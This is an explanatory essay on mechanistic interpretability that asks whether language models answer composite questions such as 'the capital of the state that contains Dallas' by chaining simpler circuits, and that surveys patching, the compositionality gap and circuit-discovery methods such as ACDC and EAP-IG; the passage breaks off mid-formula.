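# Are complex capabilities in language models built from simpler circuits? How to test for composition inside a model

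## Circuits, and the idea that large skills are made of small ones

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its designers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps by which the finished model adds two numbers or works out who gave a ring to whom. Those steps are somewhere in its learned parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the steps. A main unit of description in this field is the circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one behaviour. Researchers have described circuits for a number of simple tasks. It is less clear whether a model's harder skills are built by joining such circuits together, or whether training produces a new mechanism for each skill.

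### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then changes that vector in a series of layers. Every layer holds several attention heads, which work side by side, followed by one MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). These heads and blocks are the model's components. None of them replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so that at any depth the vector is the embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it. With h(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ,

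h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + heads(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where heads(ℓ) is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and MLP(ℓ) is the output of its MLP block, which takes the stream as the heads have left it. (The formula omits normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each component reads it, which researchers can mostly absorb into the neighbouring weights.)

An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's position, or the more it "attends" to it. The head then combines a third set of vectors, the values, according to these weights and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Because queries and keys determine where the information comes from while values determine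 what it is, the source and the content can vary independently. An MLP block applies a nonlinear transformation to one position at a time. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate attention with routing information and MLP blocks with transforming it and retrieving facts.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction. Since the stream is a sum and the final matrix is linear, each logit is also a sum, apart from the normalisation, with one term for every component. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one head adds to the logit of one token. That direct contribution is only part of a component's effect, because its output also enters the input of every later component.

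We can draw this computation as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one enters the input of another. Because all components use the same stream, the full graph connects each of them to every later one. Many of these edges may carry very little information. A single head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or thousands, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, two heads can easily use separate parts of it and never interact. A circuit is a sparse subgraph, meaning a few components and some of the connections between them, that is causally responsible for a given behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, and Barez and colleagues say the field still finds it hard to describe behaviours that unfold over a long answer.

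### Switching a component off, and swapping its activation

Showing that a subgraph is causally responsible requires intervening on it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) includes an example that can be shortened to "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to". The correct continuation is "Matthew". A convenient measure of success is the logit of "Matthew" minus the logit of "Robert", which is positive when the model gives the correct name the higher logit.

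Ablation means switching a component off and recording how this difference changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation (the vector it outputs) with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over many texts, which removes what is particular to this sentence and keeps what the component outputs everywhere. Resample ablation uses the activation from some other input. The choice matters because later components may never receive a vector of zeros in normal operation, so part of the damage from zero ablation may come from the unusual input rather than the lost information.

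Activation patching chooses the other input with care. Let the second sentence be "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Matthew gave a ring to", which calls for "Robert". The researcher runs the model on the second sentence and stores the activations, then runs it on the first with one head's activation replaced by its stored counterpart, while everything downstream recomputes as usual. The effect of the head is

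effect = (logit difference in the normal run) − (logit difference in the patched run)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is 4 on the first sentence and −4 on the second, and that patching one head lowers it from 4 to 1. The effect is 3 out of the 8 points that separate the two sentences. The sentences differ only in who gives the ring, so a head that only supplies grammar, or the information that a name should come next, should have much the same activation in both and show almost no effect. A head with a large effect carries information about the giver, or something computed from it. If the second sentence were about two other people, the same procedure would pick up heads that carry the names themselves, so the choice of sentences determines what the experiment tests.

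A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, so removing a component may do little harm even if it contributes in the normal run. Even a large effect doesn't by itself show what operation the component performs.

### Wheels, windows and cars

The study of circuits began with image classifiers. In the essay *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), a group then at OpenAI, made three claims about neural networks that they labelled speculative: networks consist of features that a person can understand, weights connect these features into circuits that a person can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. The direction is often a single neuron and sometimes a combination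 of several.

Olah and colleagues took their examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. Each of these neurons takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the weights on that input are themselves arranged in a curve, so that at each point along it the neuron responds to a short piece of curve running in the right direction. To test this interpretation, they set the weights by hand and got a detector that behaved much like the learned one. In a later layer, they found a neuron that detects cars. Window detectors excite it in the upper part of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it in the lower part. This larger ability is built from smaller ones, since the network first detects windows and wheels and then uses the results to detect cars.

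In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of giving cars a neuron of their own. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can store more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them. Later layers can tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. Because of superposition, single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons took on several meanings even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If the hypothesis holds, it complicates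 any comparison between tasks, because two tasks may use different features inside the same attention head or MLP block. Whether they share anything can then depend on whether the researcher counts whole components, neurons or features.

### An induction head, step by step

Elhage and colleagues extended the search for circuits to transformers, starting with models of one or two layers that had attention heads and no MLP blocks. In the one-layer models, each head could do little more than link an earlier word and the current word to a likely next one. A typical defect is that a head raising the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot handle the three words jointly. Much of the capacity of these models went into crude copying. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied earlier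 tokens to places where they seemed plausible.

With a second layer, a model can form an induction head, which completes a pattern of the form "A B … A" with "B", whatever A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which an induction head raises the probability of "sat". To do so, the head has to attend to the earlier "sat". A head in the first layer has no good way to find it. Its keys come from the embeddings, so the key at "sat" contains information about the word "sat" but not about the word before it.

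The two-layer model solves this with a pair of heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the stream. The stream at "sat" then contains both the token "sat" and the information that "cat" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the final "cat" from the current token. It computes its keys from what the first head wrote, so the key at "sat" encodes "preceded by cat" and matches the query. The induction head then attends to "sat" and copies it to the final position, which raises the logit for "sat". When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

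The same thing shows in the algebra. Write e(j) for the embedding of the token at position j, P for the matrix through which the previous-token head copies, and W for the product of the induction head's query and key matrices. After the first layer the stream at position j is roughly e(j) + P e(j−1). Leaving aside what the first head adds on the query side, the score that decides how much position i attends to position j is

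score(i, j) ≈ e(i)ᵀ W e(j) + e(i)ᵀ W P e(j−1)

The first term compares the current token with the token at j, which a one-layer head can also do. The second compares the current token with the token before j, which is possible only because the earlier head has put e(j−1) at position j. If the product WP gives high values for identical tokens and low values for different ones, the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since one head's output enters another's keys. Outputs can also enter the queries (Q-composition) or the values (V-composition).

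The evidence for this account is unusually good. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary statistics about which words follow which were no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. In the weights of all the induction heads, the matrix that should match identical tokens and the matrix that should copy them also had the properties the account requires. The circuit in the trained model is a little larger than the minimal one, though. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a software error in their diagram of which heads feed which, which is based on a score computed from the weights. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. They also note that models whose residual stream contains position information can implement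 induction by a second algorithm, so the behaviour alone does not show which circuit produces it.

The case is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They define induction heads by behaviour, not by mechanism, and propose that a looser form of these heads, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, accounts for most in-context learning. In-context learning here means the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Removing the heads greatly reduces this improvement in small attention-only models. The evidence in large models is mainly correlational. For example, the heads and the improvement appear together, and abruptly, early in training.

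In the induction circuit, one component uses the result of another. The first marks each token with its predecessor, and the second needs those marks to find a match. But marking tokens with their predecessors is too small a step to count as a skill. It is a large extrapolation from this to the claim that a model answers a two-part question by running its circuit for the first part and passing the answer to its circuit for the second, and neither the car detector nor the induction head provides evidence for that claim.

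### What depends on the answer

Circuit analysis is slow, and critics have long complained that each result covers only one narrow task. In the worst case Merullo and colleagues describe, a model uses a different mechanism for every task. Researchers would then have to find about as many circuits as the model has tasks, and knowing one circuit would not help them predict another. Even with a circuit for every task, they would understand the model no better than when they started.

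If models reuse circuits and chain them, a few circuits can produce many procedures. Twenty operations, each able to take the output of any of the twenty, including itself, give 400 two-step procedures and 8,000 three-step ones. A researcher who understood the twenty operations and how they connect would have a start on understanding all of these procedures. The architecture allows such chains. Elhage and colleagues observe that a head that finds the subject of a clause and a head that finds the previous clause could together act as a "virtual" head that finds the subject of the previous clause. As layers are added, the number of heads grows linearly and the number of possible two-head chains grows quadratically. In the two-layer model they studied, however, these chains contributed very little, and the suggestion that they matter more in large models was a guess.

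A model can also reuse components across two tasks without chaining the tasks, meaning that neither is a stage in the other. Almost any task whose answer already appears in the text requires a step that copies it to the output, and a model may well use the same heads for that step everywhere. This reuse would shorten the list of parts, and ablating the copying heads would hurt both tasks, making them look alike. But a list of the parts they share would not explain how a hard skill is built from easier ones.

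## What has to be shown, and on which tasks

Consider the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". The correct continuation is "Austin". Someone who doesn't know the answer by heart would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. If x is Dallas, f gives the state that contains a city and g gives the capital of a state, then

f(x) = Texas and g(f(x)) = Austin

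A task of this form is a composite task, and Texas is its intermediate result. Researchers who work on factual questions also call each step a "hop" and the entity in the middle the "bridge entity". *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

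A model can solve a composite task without using composition. A list that paired each city with the capital of its state would give the right answers without mentioning any state. Composition means that the model computes f(x) in one sub-circuit and passes the result to another that applies g. A sub-circuit is the circuit of a simpler task, considered as a possible part of the circuit of a harder one. Showing composition therefore requires evidence that the model computes Texas and uses it to get to Austin, and that it does this with the same components that answer "The state that contains Dallas is" and "The capital of Texas is" when each is the whole prompt. A model with separate components for the harder task might still work in two steps, but it would not have built the harder skill from the circuits of the easier ones.

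### Four ways to get to Austin

A model may reach a correct answer by composition, or by a direct mechanism that goes from x to g(f(x)) without computing f(x). The simplest direct mechanism is a stored association, such as one between Dallas and Austin, which appear together in many texts. But a direct mechanism can also be a general rule. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports that models are more likely to skip the intermediate result on tasks where the same shift in vector space leads from each input to its answer. Such a rule could work even for an input that the model has never seen together with its answer.

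A model can also reach the right answer by adding up partial cues. Each logit is a sum, so the right answer can get the highest logit from several contributions even if none of them singles it out. In a made-up example, the word "Dallas" adds 3 points to the logits of Texan names such as Austin and Houston, and the word "capital" adds 3 points to those of state capitals such as Austin and Sacramento. Austin then has 6 points and the others have 3, although no component has looked up the capital of Texas. Yang and colleagues think it unlikely that one algorithm governs a large model's predictions outside tightly controlled settings. They expect a mixture of pathways, from matching words that often occur together to true multi-hop reasoning.

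General machinery is a different kind of rival explanation because it can't account for the answer by itself. It consists of components that almost every task uses, such as the heads that copy an answer to the output. A researcher who finds these components in all three circuits might take them for a sign of composition, but they don't explain why the answer is Austin and not Houston.

| Explanation | Overlap between circuits | Ablating the circuit of f | Replacing Texas with California inside the model | Untrained combinations |
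|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | The composite circuit contains much of the circuits of f and g | f and the composite task fail; g and the controls suffer much less | The answer becomes Sacramento | Correct where both parts are correct, provided that the sub-circuit for g can use the value from f |
| Direct mechanism | Any amount; high if both tasks look up Dallas with the same components | f fails; the composite task survives, unless it shares the lookup of Dallas | The answer stays Austin | Wrong if the model stores pairs one by one; possibly correct if one rule covers them all |
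| General machinery | High, and about as high with unrelated tasks | All tasks fail, including the controls | No particular shift towards Sacramento | No prediction of its own |
| Partial cues | High where the tasks use the same cues | The composite task weakens, on some items more than on others | Californian names gain; Austin keeps its other support | Correct where the cues agree; wrong where a strong cue favours another answer |

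To replace the intermediate result, a researcher leaves the prompt about Dallas unchanged and overwrites the activation that represents Texas with one that represents California. Researchers at Anthropic have made this swap with a Dallas prompt. It is an interchange intervention, meaning activation patching used to test whether the output changes as it would under a proposed algorithm. The test separates composition from a direct mechanism, but partial cues are harder to exclude. If the swap moves the entire Texan cue to Californian names, Sacramento ends up with 6 points and Austin with 3, and the answer changes just as it would under composition. Changing the question to "The governor of the state that contains Dallas is" can help, because the cue would still add 3 points to Austin, whereas a sub-circuit that looks up capitals should add nothing.

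Several rows of the table can be true of the same model. A model that composes also has general machinery, and ablating all of f's circuit will probably harm every task somewhat. The ablation therefore supports composition only if it harms the composite task clearly more than it harms the controls.

### What overlap leaves open

Suppose the circuit of the composite task has 20 components, the circuit of f has 15, and 10 belong to both. If the model composes, these ten may work out that Dallas is in Texas. If it uses a direct mechanism, they may retrieve everything the model has stored about Dallas, including its state and its association with Austin, while other components select what the prompt asks for. Alternatively, they may carry information from "Dallas" to the last position, as they would for any subject, or raise the logits of all tokens related to Texas. The overlap is ten components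 in all four cases, so its size can't distinguish them. A comparison with an unrelated task can identify components that carry information for any subject, since they would appear in that task's circuit too. It can't separate the other three explanations, because an unrelated task involves neither Dallas nor Texas.

Low overlap doesn't rule out composition either. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented entities and relations, so they knew exactly what it had seen. When they asked it for a single fact, the lower layers retrieved the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output. When they asked a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity, so the upper layers had to apply the second relation. On this account, the model applies g, the second relation, in different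 layers in the two tasks. A researcher who compared the circuit for g alone with the circuit for the two-hop task might find few shared components for that step, even though the model computes an intermediate result and uses it.

The same experiment shows why calling a combination "untrained" is not enough. The model saw every fact during training, but it saw two-hop questions about only some of them. It learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. When only the second fact had, accuracy improved later and less. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training went on. The lower layers still formed the correct bridge entity in these cases, but the upper layers had never learned to look up the second fact from an internal representation.

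Zhang and colleagues tested this diagnosis by training the upper layers on the missing facts in the form of activations, without showing them any two-hop questions. Performance on the failing combinations improved substantially. They also tried running the information twice through layers with the same weights. This let the model use the same machinery for both hops, and it generalised to every kind of combination. So a failure on an untrained combination doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on stored pairs. It may have the intermediate answer, the equivalent of Texas, but no component late enough in the network to find the capital. A small model trained on invented facts differs greatly from a commercial one, but *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews work on language models that also points to the second hop as the bottleneck.

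### Behaviour, mechanism and history

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) complained that researchers mean different things when they say that a model is or isn't compositional. Researchers use the word for at least three claims. The behavioural claim is that the model succeeds at the composite task whenever it succeeds at the parts, including in combinations it hasn't seen before. The mechanistic claim is that the model computes f(x) in one sub-circuit and uses the result in another. The historical claim is that the model first acquired the parts and then built the harder skill out of them.

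None of these follows from the others. A model trained on composite questions from the start might develop both steps together, so its mechanism would be compositional even though neither step was ever a separate skill. Another model might at first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, but after enough repetitions store the link between Dallas and Austin directly. It would have learned the skill from its parts but no longer use them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between explanations that reproduce a model's outputs and explanations whose intermediate steps also match the model's. The formula g(f(x)) could reproduce every output even if the model reaches those outputs by different steps.

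People have long disagreed about whether compositional behaviour requires a compositional mechanism. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 simple sentences. One speaker could understand the language by knowing the 20 words and how to combine them, while another could have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. The two would behave identically on those 100 sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name, z, in one sentence, Fz, and testing whether the speaker also understands Gz and Hz. A speaker who had learned each sentence separately would have no basis for understanding them.

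Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument that the behaviour requires the mechanism, in their 1988 critique of neural networks. People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if their mental representations have parts, because the two sentences consist of the same parts combined in the same way. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that in a network without such structure, the two abilities would be independent, so there would be no reason to expect them to occur together. They also argued that a network that did show the behaviour reliably would merely have implemented a classical symbol system.

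David Chalmers objected that this argument proves too much. It rests on basic features of neural networks that networks implementing a symbol system also have, so it would show that even those networks cannot behave systematically. Russin and colleagues separate the two halves of the challenge. They would use behavioural tests to decide whether networks reproduce the behaviour, and look at the inner workings to decide whether a network merely implements a symbol system. Language models have no built-in symbolic parts, and Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, regard it as an open question whether networks need such parts or learn compositional solutions without them. Khandelwal and Pavlick find correct answers both with and without a detectable trace of the intermediate result, which counts against strictly requiring such a trace, though their methods may have missed some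 traces.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, put more weight on examining a model's internals. In one animal psychology experiment they describe, the subject sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair. Some researchers took success as proof that an animal grasps the relation "same", but later work showed that certain animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display. A test that allows such alternative solutions gives no evidence about representations, whether the subject succeeds or fails. When a test rules them out, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer compositional representations from success, but Vegner and colleagues think proof still requires examining the model. Failure is ambiguous even in a valid test, because a model may have the right representations and lose them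 at a later stage. For example, the network that Zhang and colleagues trained forms the bridge entity but still gives the wrong answer.

A model could answer a fixed set of questions from a stored list of answers, without composing simpler circuits. New combinations are a better test because success on them rules out a plain list. However, one general rule could still produce that success, and so could a set of cues that happen to agree with the right answers. How strongly success supports composition therefore depends on how many alternatives the researcher has excluded, which depends largely on the choice of tasks.

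### Tasks and controls

For the running example, a minimal set looks like this:

| Task | Prompt | Answer | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| f alone | The state that contains Dallas is | Texas | The circuit of the first part |
| g alone | The capital of Texas is | Austin | The circuit of the second part |
| Composite | The capital of the state that contains Dallas is | Austin | The circuit of the whole |
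| Unrelated control | The opposite of "hot" is | cold | Machinery that any short question uses |
| Control with the same answer format | Ann lives in Austin and Bob lives in Boston. Ann lives in | Austin | Components that write out the name of a city |

Without the last row, components that merely favour city names could be mistaken for the sub-circuit of g. Another useful control is a question about Dallas that doesn't involve its state, such as the name of its football team. Components that also matter for this question probably retrieve facts about Dallas in general, so their presence in the composite circuit is weak evidence that the model has computed Texas.

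Each row stands for a set of items with different cities, states and words. The prompts should match as closely as possible in length and layout, because a circuit found on long prompts may differ from one found on short prompts for reasons unrelated to f or g. Studies also differ in how explicitly they state the task. Yang and colleagues name both steps in the prompt. Khandelwal and Pavlick instead give the model ten pairs of inputs and answers, then a new input on its own, to avoid pushing it towards the compositional route. For the Dallas example, such a prompt would list cities beside capitals and end with "Dallas". With this format, an error can also mean the model has not worked out which task the examples illustrate.

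The comparison should include only items on which the model gets both parts right. If it places Dallas in Oklahoma, a wrong answer to the composite question is no evidence about composition. We also can't expect to find a working circuit for f on inputs where the model gets f wrong. Filtering can leave too few items to study. Khandelwal and Pavlick began with 18 tasks, among them finding the Spanish word for a word's opposite, the birth year of a book's author, and twice the sum of a number and 100. To study mechanisms, they also required a correct answer to the composite question. For a 3-billion-parameter model from Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, this left fewer than ten items in six of the 18 tasks, which they dropped. Findings about mechanism therefore concern tasks that the model can already do some of the time, and may not carry over to those it nearly always fails.

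The intermediate result should also be unique. To get from "bogus" to "auténtico", a model can find the opposite, "authentic", and translate it, or it can translate "bogus" first and find the opposite in Spanish. Khandelwal and Pavlick look for both intermediate values in such cases. The problem is worse in arithmetic, since 2(x + 100) equals 2x + 200, and a model that computes 2x + 200 never forms x + 100. The steps of the Dallas task have only one order, because cities do not have capitals, but some items are still unusable. The capital of the state that contains Tulsa is Oklahoma City, so the answer begins with the intermediate result, and a trace of "Oklahoma" inside the model could represent either the state or the start of the answer. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples has the same defect, because the Toyota Alphard is made by Toyota, which has its headquarters in a city called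 Toyota.

### Shortcuts

Some test items allow a shortcut, which is a way to get the right answer without the composition being tested. The most common source of shortcuts is text in which x and the answer appear together. Dallas is therefore a poor test item, though a convenient illustration, and a small town that few texts mention alongside Austin would be better. Where the training text is public, researchers can search it for such pairs and remove them. They can also delete part of the prompt. If a model still answers "Austin" when the prompt no longer mentions a city, it is guessing a likely capital, and its answer to the full question isn't evidence that it has combined anything.

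Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, build exclusions of this kind into their test. They assemble chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and discard any chain in which two entities that are not neighbours are directly linked in the database, or in which a later entity appears in the name of an earlier one. In one version of the test, they state the facts in the prompt and give every entity an invented name, so the model can't rely on memory. They also mix in 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model can't simply pick the only answer of the right type. Even with these rules, two entities with no link in Wikidata may still be named in the same paragraph of the training text.

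A stricter method is to teach the model facts that nobody has ever written down. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models, or trained finished models further, on such synthetic facts. The models, which included Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, failed to combine two synthetic facts but could combine a synthetic fact with a natural one. The original training data can't have contained those answers, so the successes are strong evidence that a model can connect two facts without writing out the steps. The failures are harder to interpret. A model may store facts learned in fine-tuning differently from facts it has met in many contexts, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a fact may need to have appeared in a second hop during training before the model can use it there.

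### The compositionality gap

Even with clean items and known parts, models often fail at the whole. Khandelwal and Pavlick trace the name for this, the compositionality gap, to Press and colleagues (2022), who asked models of the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The gap is the share of composite questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both parts right:

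gap = 1 − (items with both parts and the whole correct) / (items with both parts correct)

If a model answers both parts of 60 items correctly but only 36 of the composite questions, the gap is 40%. The gap measures only behaviour, so the 36 correct answers could come from composition, from stored pairs or from a mixture of the two.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap, the share of composite questions a model fails even though it can answer their parts, on four of their tasks with 100 items each. It fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, and from 74% to 49% between the smallest and largest models of OLMo 2, another open family. The improvement slowed as models grew, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap varied even more between tasks, ranging from 20% to 100% for the 3-billion-parameter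 model on the full set. How often that model knew both parts of a task did not predict how often it solved the whole.

The gap was smaller for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about the cause of o4-mini's smaller gap, because the model is proprietary and can use external tools. Written steps also change what the test measures. Once a model has written "Dallas is in Texas", Texas is part of its input, and the remaining task is close to computing g alone. A smaller gap with written steps is therefore not evidence that the model passes f(x) from one sub-circuit to another in a single run through its layers.

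Recent models still have this gap when reasoning is switched off. Detkov and colleagues tested 15 open models in 2026 and reported detailed results for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. When these models had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly, although they knew every fact involved, which is a gap of 36–63%. On questions with four or more hops, their accuracy was at most 12%. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 39% for the largest Llama 3 model, which is within the two-hop range, but the two sets of questions are too different for a comparison over time.

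Grading errors can inflate a measured composition gap. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models on mathematics problems and classifies 33–48% of problem families as composition gaps, depending on the model. Another language model reviewed these cases and attributed 22–29% of them to grading or formatting errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program couldn't read. Excluding those cases lowered the range to 24–37% of problem families. Khandelwal and Pavlick count only exact matches with the expected answer, so their figures may include similar errors.

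Much of the difficulty goes away if the facts are in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues supplied them, the same DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. How much this helps seems to depend on the model and the kind of problem. *Physics of Language Models* describes a 2026 experiment with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave three people's birth years, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked when one of these other people was born. Guessing would score 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50–60 points as a list of links. The three main models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but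 could name a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time, perhaps because they had to follow several branches and rule out the direct neighbours.

Putting the facts in the prompt helps a study of circuits because the model gives many correct answers to analyse and has few ways to answer from memory. But it also changes f and g. To name the state that contains Dallas, the model now has to find the sentence that gives the state and copy the name from it. The circuits for that may have little in common with those that retrieve the same fact from the model's weights.

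## Finding the circuits of the parts and of the whole

To test whether a model answers the Dallas question by composition, a researcher first needs circuits for f (the state that contains a city), g (the capital of a state), the composite task and the control tasks. To find each circuit, the researcher pairs each prompt with a slightly altered one that has a different answer, and chooses a measure of how well the model does the task. The researcher then scores the parts of the network by their effect on this measure, keeps the parts with the largest effects, and checks whether the resulting subgraph can do the task without the rest of the model. Different choices at each step can give different circuits for the same task.

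### Clean and corrupted inputs

The original prompt is the clean input and the altered one is the corrupted input. For the composite task, the pair could be "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" and the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which changes the correct answer to "Sacramento". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other.

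As with the sentences about the ring, the circuit leaves out components that respond only to what the two prompts have in common. To find a component that only detects that the question is about a capital, the researcher would have to change the word "capital" instead. The circuits of f and the composite task are therefore comparable only if the researcher changes the city in both. The prompt for g has no city, so the natural change is from Texas to California. The circuit of g will include components that read the state's name from the prompt, which the composite task does not need, so the circuits of g and the composite task will differ somewhat even if the model composes.

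The usual metric is the logit difference between the clean answer and the corrupted one. When many answers are correct, researchers add up probabilities instead. In the Greater-Than task, for example, the prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and any ending above 17 is right. A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities p for all possible next tokens y with the subgraph's probabilities q:

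D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the subgraph's is zero when the two agree completely and positive otherwise. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) found it the least flawed of the metrics they tried. A subgraph's logit difference can be larger than the full model's, so a search that maximises logit difference may end with a subgraph that does the task better than the model does and therefore describes the model poorly.

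### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues also automated the search itself. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph G and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces what the later component receives from the earlier one with the value from the corrupted run, and leaves everything else that reads the earlier component alone. With H for the subgraph that remains at that point, it removes the edge for good if

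D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

A higher threshold τ removes more edges and so leaves a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on GPT-2 Small, which is still a standard test case for circuit research. On the Greater-Than task, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC is slow because every edge needs its own run through the model, and larger models have both more edges and slower runs. The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges. Another weakness concerns negative heads, which lower the logit of the correct answer. Removing such a head improves the logit difference, so an algorithm that optimises this metric discards it even though the model uses it. With KL divergence, ACDC kept the negative heads in the ring-giving task only when τ was very small. (Researchers call this task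 indirect object identification, or IOI.)

### Estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let z be the output of component u on the clean input, z′ its output on the corrupted input, and L a loss, such as the metric with its sign reversed. The score of the edge from u to v is

EAP(u → v) = (z′ − z)ᵀ ∇L

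where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, taken on the clean input. The formula treats the loss as a straight line between the two inputs and extends the slope at one end all the way to the other.

That fails where the curve flattens. In an invented example, an activation is 5 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference rises one for one with the activation until both reach 2.5, then stays at 2.5 however much higher the activation goes. Corrupting the activation therefore lowers the logit difference by 2.5, but EAP gives a score of zero because the slope at 5 is zero.

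To deal with this, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the two inputs. If e and e′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts,

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ − z)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1, …, m

If the activation in the example changes evenly from one input to the other and m = 5, the slopes at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The score is 5 × 0.4 = 2, close to the true effect of 2.5. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice, so the method needs only a few times as much compute as EAP.

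They compared both methods with direct patching of every edge on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. On subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG avoided this failure. When the model had to name the country for a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits were clearly more faithful at every size. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while direct patching quickly passed 80%, so the approximation evidently loses something important to that task.

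Relevance patching (RelP) keeps EAP's product of an activation difference and a second factor, but replaces the gradient:

RelP(n) = (z′ − z)ᵀ ρ

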